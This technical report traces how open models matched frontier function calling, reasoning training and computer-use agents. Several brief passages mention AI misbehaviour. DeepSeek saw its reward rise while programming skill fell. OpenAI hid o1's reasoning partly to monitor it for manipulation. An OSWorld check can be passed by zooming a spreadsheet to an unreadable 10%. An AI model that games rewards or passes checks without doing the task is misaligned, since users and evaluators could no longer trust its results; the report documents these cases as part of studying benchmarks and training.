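Researchers had already published much of the idea. Willison described OpenAI's feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) described how Meta had trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar and a translator.

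The untrained model first inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, guided by a few examples for each tool. The team ran the calls and kept one only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words once it has seen the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. Take a sentence in which 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator's answer to 400/1400 helps the model to predict "29%", so that call stays. Fine-tuning on the remaining calls taught the model when to use a tool as well as how. Toolformer then beat the much larger GPT-3 at completing factual statements, and used the question-answering tool for 98% of them.

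Developers could not give Toolformer a new function by describing the function, and Meta did not release the trained model, so Toolformer cannot serve as the end point of an interval.

About three weeks before OpenAI released function calling, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published *Gorilla*, with the code, data and weights of a version of LLaMA 7B that wrote calls to 1,645 machine-learning models in three public collections. GPT-4 wrote the requests used to train it. The table gives results for one collection, Torch Hub, when the tested models received no documentation.

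| Model | Correct (%) | Invented a call (%) | Chose the wrong call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 59.1 | 7.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 18.8 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 18.8 | 65.6 | 15.6 |

Gorilla beat GPT-4 because it invented far fewer API calls, although it chose the wrong call more often. The comparison favours Gorilla because the team split the requests, but not the underlying calls, between training and testing, so Gorilla had probably seen most of these calls in training.

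Gorilla could read one item of documentation added to its prompt, but it wrote a line of Python for a single field and did not choose among functions that a developer had described. If it counts as function calling, the working-version interval is minus one month, or plus two months if counted from OpenAI's announcement of plugins in March.

| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from OpenAI's release |
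|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, machine-learning calls only | Gorilla (UC Berkeley) | May 2023 | –1 |
| Working version, functions described in the prompt | ToolLLaMA (Tsinghua University and others) | July 2023 | 2 |
| Working version, specialised model returning JSON | OpenFunctions (UC Berkeley) | November 2023 | 5 |
| Score match, Berkeley leaderboard (near tie) | NexusRaven-V2 (Nexusflow) | December 2023 | 6 |
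| Score match, Berkeley leaderboard (clear) | OpenFunctions v2 (UC Berkeley) | February 2024 | 8 |
| Open recipe | ToolLLaMA | July 2023 | 2 |
| Open recipe with a competitive model | APIGen (Salesforce) | June 2024 | 12 |
| Independent rerun | None known | – | More than 39 |

### Specialised open models

ToolLLaMA was trained on examples that ChatGPT wrote for a collection of more than 16,000 web services, and the data and code were published. The model could call a service that was not in its training data when given the service's description. It therefore passes both the working-version and open-recipe tests less than two months after the frontier introduction, although it relied on a closed teacher model.

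Companies had a legal reason to avoid training on closed models' outputs. *NexusRaven* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) pointed out that closed companies' terms often restrict the use of those outputs in competing commercial products. The paper presented a 13-billion-parameter model that the start-up Nexusflow had trained without any GPT-4 outputs. Srinivasan and colleagues reported that the model matched GPT-3.5, and that it clearly beat GPT-4 when their software added similar solved examples to the prompt.

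NexusRaven appeared in autumn 2023, but its exact release date is uncertain. The most certain release date for a specialised open model is 16 November, when Berkeley released the first OpenFunctions models under a free licence, according to the Gorilla project's log.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

Two correct calls can look different, because a model may reorder the arguments or leave out optional ones. The Gorilla team handled this in its first paper by parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function at the root and the arguments as branches, and comparing the trees. In February 2024 the team launched the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which applies the method to functions in several programming languages.

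The scoring program checks the function's name, the required arguments and their data types. A weather call that omits the unit can pass, but one that omits the location fails. For a second group of questions, the program runs the call and checks the result, which catches calls that look right but do not work.

A separate category contains requests that none of the functions can serve. These penalize a model that always makes a call, but a model that hardly ever makes one will score highly on them. In June 2024, one version of Mistral Small got 99.6% of these questions right but only 2% of the simplest calls.

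### Drawing level with GPT-4

The leaderboard did not exist when OpenAI introduced function calling, so the original GPT-4 version, GPT-4-0613, has only a retrospective score. The first column below comes from UC Berkeley's launch page for OpenFunctions v2. The second comes from Salesforce's *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), which copied the leaderboard standings of 15 June 2024 and added the company's own xLAM-7B.

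| Model | Launch of OpenFunctions v2 (%) | June 2024, function-calling mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-7B | – | 85.65 |
| OpenFunctions v2 (open) | 83.67 | 84.71 |
| GPT-4-0125-Preview | 85.12 | 84.65 |
| GPT-4o | – | 82.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.23 | 63.88 |
| NexusRaven-V2 (open) | 55.72 | – |
| GPT-4-0613 | 54.16 | – |

NexusRaven-V2, which Nexusflow released on 5 December 2023, was the first open-weight model in these standings to match GPT-4-0613, though its 1.6-point lead is close to a tie. OpenFunctions v2 beat GPT-4-0613 by almost 30 points in February 2024.

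GPT-4-0613 was a weak baseline on this test because four of the leaderboard's eight categories required several calls in one reply, and OpenAI's original feature returned only one at a time. OpenAI added parallel calls in November 2023, which probably explains most of the gap in scores between GPT-4-0613 and its successors. Eight months is still a fair interval, because OpenFunctions v2 also came within 1.5 points of the stronger GPT-4-0125-Preview, then a month old.

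The leaderboard's organisers also built OpenFunctions. Willison (2024) observed in *13th March 2024* that it was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten. Salesforce's result three months later makes favouritism a less likely explanation for its ranking. But Salesforce had modelled the categories of its training data on the leaderboard's, so xLAM-7B was trained on the same kinds of task that the leaderboard tests.

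Developers' own claims were much less reliable. insideHPC's *Nexusflow Unveils Open-source Generative AI Model* (2023) reported Nexusflow's claim that NexusRaven-V2 succeeded up to 7% more often than the latest GPT-4, but on Berkeley's test the model trailed GPT-4-0125-Preview by 29 points. Neither was a neutral judge, since Nexusflow had picked its own benchmarks and Berkeley had a rival model.

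Small differences in set-up also changed scores by more than the gap between open and closed models. Claude 3 Opus scored 87.65% when the testers described the functions in an ordinary prompt and 77.47% when they used Anthropic's function-calling feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell 18 points between the two dates, possibly because the model version or the questions changed.

### A recipe with open teachers

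Gorilla and ToolLLaMA relied on OpenAI's models for their data, while Berkeley and Nexusflow kept the data for OpenFunctions v2 and NexusRaven private. Salesforce avoided both problems with APIGen, which used four open-weight models to write requests and matching calls for 3,673 real functions, then filtered the results in three stages. A format check removed broken JSON and calls to functions that did not exist. APIGen then ran each remaining call and discarded those that failed. Finally, another language model judged whether the result answered the request.

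Each model wrote 40,000 examples. DeepSeek-V2-Chat had 84% accepted, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B only 34%. Salesforce published about 60,000 examples from the two models with the highest acceptance rates. Adding the rejected examples to the training data lowered the scores of both models Salesforce trained, especially the smaller one.

xLAM-7B's base model had scored 40% on the leaderboard, less than half of what xLAM-7B achieved. Anyone with standard fine-tuning software could repeat that training on the published data, which is why the competitive open-recipe interval ends here, after 12 months. No second group is known to have done so and reported the same score.

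### How later versions changed the ranking

Salesforce's examples each covered a single exchange, as did the leaderboard at the time. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* records that later versions of the leaderboard tested much more.

| Version | What the team added |
|---|---|
| 2 (August 2024) | Functions and requests contributed by businesses and open-source developers |
| 3 (September 2024) | Tasks with several turns and several steps |
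| 4 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to output format |

Many sequences of calls can reach the same goal in a long task, so comparing syntax trees is not enough to score it. According to LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*, version 3 uses 1,000 cases in settings such as travel booking and file management. The scoring program checks both the state of the simulated system and the path the model took. For example, after a request to move a file, the file must be in the new folder.

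In BFCL version 4, agentic tasks such as web search make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%, according to EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*. The remaining 30% covers single calls and the ability to refrain from calling. A model that scores 90% on that last part and 20% on the longer tasks would get 41% overall, while one that scores 80% and 60% would get 66%, even though the first would have led under the original rules. The change therefore penalises small specialists such as xLAM-7B, and a model's rank in 2024 is a poor guide to its rank now.

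Open-weight models lead the two third-party lists for BFCL versions 3 and 4, but the lists are weak evidence. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 is first of 18 models on version 3 with 77.8%. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* listed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B first on version 4 with 72.9%, followed by two smaller Qwen models. That list had only eight entries, too few to rank open models against the closed frontier.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long sequences of decisions. Most open models fell well behind closed ones on LOCA-bench's longest agent tasks. As of late 2026, open models probably match closed ones on single calls but trail them on long chains of calls.

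### Guaranteed-valid output

Constrained decoding makes invalid syntax impossible. It works during generation, when the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v) of coming next. Software first converts the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states linked by the characters that may follow. For each state s, it works out in advance the set A(s) of tokens that keep the output valid. It then replaces the model's probabilities with

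p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) for v in A(s), and 0 for every other token

where the sum runs over the tokens u in A(s). Suppose the model has reached the unit field of the weather call and gives 60% to "kelvin", 30% to "celsius" and 10% to "fahrenheit", each as one token. The software rules out "kelvin", and the others rise to 75% and 25%. Schemas that allow unlimited nesting need a more powerful grammar, which keeps track of the open brackets.

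The finished call always fits the schema, but it may still be wrong. A user who wanted kelvin will probably get celsius.

Open developers had constrained decoding first. "Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models", the paper behind the open-source library Outlines, described the finite-state method in July 2023. OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which guarantees that a response fits the developer's schema, in August 2024, so the interval is about minus 13 months. OpenAI's narrower JSON mode, which promised valid JSON but not a particular schema, also came after Outlines, in November 2023. Open developers had an advantage because constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible tokens, which anyone running an open-weight model has, while OpenAI's customers could see only a few.

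.txt, the company behind Outlines, reported that Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, scored 96.25% with the method on the leaderboard's simple calls, against 94.5% for GPT-4-0125-Preview. The same GPT-4 version got 80.2% on simple calls in the June 2024 standings, so the questions or prompts must have differed. Simple calls also suit the method particularly well, because the prompt describes only one function, so the model doesn't have to choose one.

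## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its first reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model with similar scores 4.3 months later and explained its training method. Outsiders could not repeat the whole process, from pretraining to the finished reasoning model, until 14 months after OpenAI's release.

### How the training works

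A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Earlier models could write a short one when prompted to. Reasoning models learn to write chains of thousands of tokens, because training rewards whatever leads to the right answer.

The model makes several attempts at each question, a program marks the final answers but not the reasoning behind them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving 1 point for a mathematical answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against tests. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

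This training only works with a reliable way to check answers. For requests such as creative writing, DeepSeek had to use reward models, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, so DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

DeepSeek first tried the method without any supervised fine-tuning, training R1-Zero directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself, but also acknowledges that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematical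 and programming text, including worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened habits that the base model already had.

### GRPO and a worked example

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. If the model makes G attempts and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

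Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. If 4 of them are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other results gives the following.

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
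|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard question counts for much more than another success on an easy one. If all the attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that question. The standard deviation of the rewards is then zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version for right-or-wrong rewards in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

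The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

the average over all attempts of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βD

where ρᵢ is the new probability of attempt i divided by its probability before the update. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a right attempt from the example 20% more likely raises its term from 1.73 to 2.08, and making it more likely still gains nothing. This keeps a single lucky attempt from changing the model too much. D measures drift from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for it, much as in OpenAI's human-feedback training.

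DeepSeek loosened both restraints. It replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, it set ε to 10, so a probability could grow elevenfold before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that a low limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while a very high one could make training unstable.

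PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, has an objective similar to GRPO's but estimates advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. The value model is also usually about as large as the model being trained. By dropping it, GRPO cuts the copies of the weights held in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

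GRPO takes less compute than PPO but may not produce better models. When DeepSeek compared the two on school mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT on 12 September 2024, the day it announced the technique, so the announcement and public access give the same start date. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy improved smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think. It also gives benchmark scores for o1-preview and for the stronger o1, which was not yet public, and includes a few complete chains of thought.

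OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training questions, the reward rules or the size of the model. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would require not training the chain of thought to follow company policy, and it did not want users to see such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Competitive advantage matters most for reproduction, because rivals could have trained their models to imitate the raw text, as Stanford's Alpaca team had imitated an earlier OpenAI model.

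The announcement was still useful to rivals, because it showed that the approach worked and was worth scaling up. DeepSeek already had the algorithm, GRPO, which it had introduced seven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). There, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. That model did not write the long, self-correcting reasoning that o1 introduced, so it does not count as a reproduction and the interval is not negative. Ai2's Tülu 3, whose final training stage also rewarded checkable answers, does not count for the same reason.

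### The first working version

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in late November 2024 under a permissive Apache 2 licence. Willison (2024), who tried it on 27 November, thought it was clearly inspired by o1. It wrote long reasoning, corrected itself and ran from a 20-gigabyte download, so it passes the working-version test after 2.5 months. Marco-o1, a weaker model from another Alibaba team, came out about a week earlier, but using it instead would hardly change the interval. DeepSeek had also put a preview of its reasoning model on its website in November, but it withheld the weights.

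QwQ is a reasoning model, but its training method is uncertain. ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024) noted that Alibaba had introduced it without a research paper. If the technique is defined by its training method, DeepSeek-R1 is the first confirmed open version.

### DeepSeek-R1 beside o1

DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, and published the reasoning text that OpenAI had hidden. It had built R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The training had four stages:

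1. **A small set of examples.** DeepSeek collected correct R1-Zero attempts on thousands of questions, had people and its DeepSeek-V3 chat model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model on them.
2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable questions.** It added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning.** It used about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were correct reasoning from the previous stage.
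4. **More reinforcement learning.** This stage mixed checkable questions with general requests.

The scores below are percentages. GPQA is a set of science questions written by experts. DeepInfra's *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024), the source for QwQ, does not specify which version of GPQA Alibaba used. The other models were tested on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1, as announced in September | o1, December version | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Zero | R1 |
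|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 85.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 75.8 | 71.5 |

QwQ had already passed o1-preview's launch scores in mathematics, but its 5-point lead on AIME amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems, and it was well behind in science. R1 is the first clear match in mathematics, and it also reached the level of the full o1. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, the date on its updated system card (OpenAI, 2024), and R1 followed six and a half weeks later.

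R1 scored 1.8 points below o1-preview on GPQA, a difference of fewer than four of the 198 questions. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released on the same day as R1, scored higher than o1-preview on all three benchmarks. The score-match interval is therefore 4.3 months even if the comparison includes science.

DeepSeek took the December o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily reach OpenAI's API from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts. The AIME problems were also public before July 2024, the cutoff for the pretraining data of DeepSeek's base model. DeepSeek removed documents that shared a run of ten words with test questions, but it acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases.

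Two other results make contamination an unlikely explanation for R1's success. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, held after that cutoff, R1 scored 78.8%, against 67.6% for o1-mini, the smaller model OpenAI launched with o1-preview. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's rankings corrected for differences in style. The evidence that R1 matched o1 is weaker outside mathematics and programming. R1 scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 47.0% for o1. On SemiAnalysis's composite of several benchmarks, open models caught up only after 8.5 months, with the updated R1-0528.

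### What DeepSeek kept closed

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of the method, but not the training data or training code, so R1 does not pass the open-recipe test. For example, outsiders know that the reinforcement-learning data included 26,000 mathematics and 17,000 programming problems, but they do not have a list of them.

DeepSeek has not said why it withheld the data, but its paper suggests some reasons. The company collected thousands of programming problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which may not allow others to republish them. Some prompts for its reward model came from users who had agreed to share their data to improve the model, which is narrower than agreeing to publication. The base model's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, many of them presumably under copyright. DeepSeek probably also had a commercial motive,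 since good questions with checkable answers take work to collect and rivals could use them immediately.

R1 is also not a replication of o1 in the strict sense that Cottier used for GPT-3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two architectures are identical, and the scores are not all within his 2% limit. R1 scored 35 points higher than o1-preview on AIME, and the December o1 beat R1 by 4 points on GPQA and 8 on Aider, a test of code editing. DeepSeek reached a similar result, but its method may differ from OpenAI's, and whether it also learned from OpenAI's outputs is disputed. Of Cottier's four mechanisms of diffusion, incremental research fits best, because DeepSeek was extending its own earlier work on GRPO.

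DeepSeek put the cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The total excludes the base model and earlier experiments on smaller models, so a team without a strong base model could not have done the same for $294,000. Downloading one would have greatly reduced the team's costs.

### Reruns by reinforcement learning and by distillation

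Outsiders could follow R1 by repeating the reinforcement learning on a base model, or they could instead train a model to imitate R1's published reasoning. DeepSeek itself took the second approach and released six smaller models trained on its 800,000 examples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

| Project | Released | Starting model | Training | Source of the reasoning text |
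|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun and Tsinghua University) | February 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts |
| DAPO (ByteDance and Tsinghua University) | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts |
| Open-R1, step 1 (Hugging Face) | May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenThoughts (several universities and companies) | January to June 2025 | Qwen2.5 models | Imitation | DeepSeek-R1, later also QwQ-32B |
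| Olmo 3 Think (Ai2) | November 2025 | Olmo 3 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Open-weight reasoning models, then its own attempts |

Hugging Face began Open-R1, the best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, about a week after the model came out. The launch post, *Open-R1*, had the subtitle "a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1". When readers objected, Hugging Face explained in the comments that the post introduced the project and did not claim to have reproduced R1 yet. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) reported that the team hoped to finish in a few weeks, partly by using a cluster of 768 graphics processors.

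The code page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* project lists three steps: reproducing DeepSeek's distilled models, reproducing the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and taking a base model through the whole multi-stage process. Only the first is marked complete, on 26 May 2025, four months after the project started. That step produced a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 checked reasoning traces from R1.

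| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1's 7B model | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

Open-R1's model scores about as well as DeepSeek's except on MATH, where it is 4.5 points behind. Separate tests of the same model can differ by about as much. For example, Hugging Face measured DeepSeek's 7B model at 50.8% on AIME, while DeepSeek reported 55.5%. Open-R1's result confirms that imitating R1 works as DeepSeek described, but it is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1 itself.

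OpenThoughts also concentrated on imitation. Its team published its datasets and ran more than a thousand experiments on how to choose questions and teacher models. One of its 32-billion-parameter models was the first trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size on standard benchmarks. Alpaca's team had depended on OpenAI's API, but the OpenThoughts team could download its teacher models, and no company could withdraw them later.

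A separate project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, carried out the second step of Open-R1's plan. DeepSeek had tried R1-Zero's method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47% on AIME. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same model and reached 48% with about a tenth of the training steps. It used PPO instead of GRPO, with the setting that had let PPO nearly match GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison. The result is good evidence that the effect does not depend on GRPO or on DeepSeek's private questions.

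DAPO, a modified GRPO, reached 50% from the same base model. Its developers reported that plain GRPO had stalled at 30%, so something in DeepSeek's published account was probably missing or hard to apply. Their largest gain, about eight points, came from replacing questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because GRPO's advantage is zero on those questions. They published the code, the weights and about 17,000 mathematics questions.

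Both projects pass the open-recipe test for the reinforcement learning but not for the whole model, because Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Their AIME scores of about 50% are level with QwQ-32B-Preview's and slightly above o1-preview's, but far below R1's 79.8%. Alibaba's final QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, showed that a model of this size could do better. Alibaba claimed that it performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters (Willison, 2025), but did not publish a recipe.

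Open-R1 did not go beyond its first step. In June 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* noted that the project had not posted an update for more than a year. Another recommended Ai2's Olmo as an example of a fully open training process. Olmo 3 Think, which Ai2 released in November 2025, is the first reasoning model with 32 billion parameters whose pretraining data, later training data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Ai2 combined the two routes, first training the model on reasoning written by other open models and then applying reinforcement learning. The published files are enough to repeat the work, but recreating all of them would also require the other open models.

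| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working version | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Score match, mathematics only | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Score match, mathematics and science | DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Published method, without data or code | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Open recipe, from a downloaded base model | Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | 5 |
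| Open recipe, including pretraining | Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | 14 |
| Independent rerun, with different data and algorithm | Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | 5 |
| Independent rerun of a complete recipe | None known | – | More than 24 |

Many researchers have since used DAPO's code and data as a baseline for their own methods. This is a looser check than a full rerun, because they often use smaller models and their own methods look better when the baseline is weak.

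### Olympiad mathematics

Proofs were the obvious gap in this kind of training, and the leading companies began to address it in 2025. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded its proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think, whose proofs the olympiad's coordinators had graded.

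On 27 November DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open-weight model with a claim to gold-medal performance on the same problems. Because no program can mark an ordinary written proof, DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs, then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and repairing faults in its own work.

The interval from OpenAI's announcement is 4.3 months, the same as for o1-preview and R1. The interval from public access would be shorter and could be negative, because neither company had released its July system at the time of its announcement. The faster version of Deep Think that Google gave subscribers in August reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

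The match is also less certain than R1's, because DeepSeek made its claim four months after the problems and solutions became public, and the olympiad's coordinators did not grade the proofs. As with R1, DeepSeek published the weights and the method but not the training data.

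## Computer use

Open developers took about three months to match the first widely available computer-use system, a test version that Anthropic released in October 2024. Two days after they did, OpenAI released Operator, a much stronger agent, and open models took another eight months to reach its score.

### The loop of screenshots and actions

If a user asks an agent to add page numbers to an open document, the model receives a screenshot and returns an action such as click(212, 41), where the numbers are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. The click opens a menu, which appears in the next screenshot, and the model clicks the entry for page numbers. Screenshots and actions continue to alternate until the model returns an action that ends the task.

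Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, list twelve such actions, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing keys and waiting. At step i the model draws its next action from the distribution

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sᵢ)

where I is the user's instruction, each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. Screenshots take up many tokens, so the team kept only the latest three as images and summarised earlier steps in text.

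Anthropic supplied only the model, so customers had to provide the computer, as Willison (2024) pointed out on launch day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*.

Locating things on the screen is hard because the targets are small. An icon 20 pixels square covers about one part in 5,000 of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. An agent can choose the right button and still miss it, as a smartphone agent does in an example from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to a described element in professional software. On this benchmark, *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 0.8% and Anthropic's system at 17.1%. Anthropic's system found 23.4% of the text targets but only 7.1% of the icons.

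A model can locate screen elements well and still complete few tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B located elements about as well as a small OpenCUA model in one test, but it completed about 4% of full desktop tasks, compared with 23% for the OpenCUA model.

Mistakes are the other difficulty, because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never repairs an error, finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Qin and colleagues describe agents that keep clicking a button that does not respond. They blame the training data, since people who record demonstrations usually record only correct steps, which leaves few examples of recovering from a mistake.

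A team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, collected its model's own failures. Annotators marked the wrong step and supplied a better one, then wrote the step that should follow if the mistake had already happened. For example, if the agent closed a web page it meant to bookmark, the next step was to reopen the page. Training the 72-billion-parameter model to prefer the corrected steps raised its score on desktop tasks from 18.8% to 22.7%.

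### When computer use arrived

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the public beta of computer use on 22 October 2024. The interval starts on that date because any developer could then use the feature through the API. Anthropic called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and warned that Claude still had difficulty with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

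OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the underlying model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use Operator, in a browser window inside ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*.

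Two earlier systems make the start date arguable. In September 2022 Adept, an American start-up, demonstrated ACT-1, which clicked and typed in web pages through a browser extension, but did not open it to the public. In December 2023 Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, published the weights of CogAgent, which read screenshots of websites and phones and returned positions to click.

The working-version interval is minus ten months, because CogAgent came out before the frontier introduction. CogAgent was weak, though. Even an updated version from December 2024 completed only 8.1% of desktop tasks, compared with 14.9% for Claude. If ACT-1 counted as the introduction, the interval would be plus 15 months.

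### OSWorld and its versions

Both companies reported launch scores on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its partners released in April 2024. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task has an instruction, a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script that inspects the computer at the end. The script does not check the steps the agent took. When the benchmark came out, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best AI configuration completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru.

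The scripts sometimes score tasks incorrectly. Epoch AI describes a task in which a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom and the agent is told to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10% passes.

On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* announced fixes for about 300 reported problems with the benchmark. Websites had changed or started blocking automated visitors, and some scoring scripts had rejected valid answers. For instance, one task asked the agent to join two data files without specifying how to handle their header rows, and the new script accepts any reasonable way. On the benchmark's official page, *OSWorld*, the lab asks anyone who runs the new version to compare their results only with new ones. Epoch AI found that the lab had since changed another 10% of the instructions, and that about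 10% of tasks still had serious errors.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks in June 2026 with 108 long ones, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, versus two minutes for the originals. In one, the agent must file an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email may arrive midway and change what it should claim. The scripts check about 27 points per task. XLANG Lab reports both the share of tasks an agent fully completes and a partial score that gives credit for each point.

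The same model can therefore have several very different scores.

| Model | Test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's model | Original OSWorld, OpenAI's launch figure | 38.1 |
| Operator's model | Corrected OSWorld, up to 15 steps | 26.0 |
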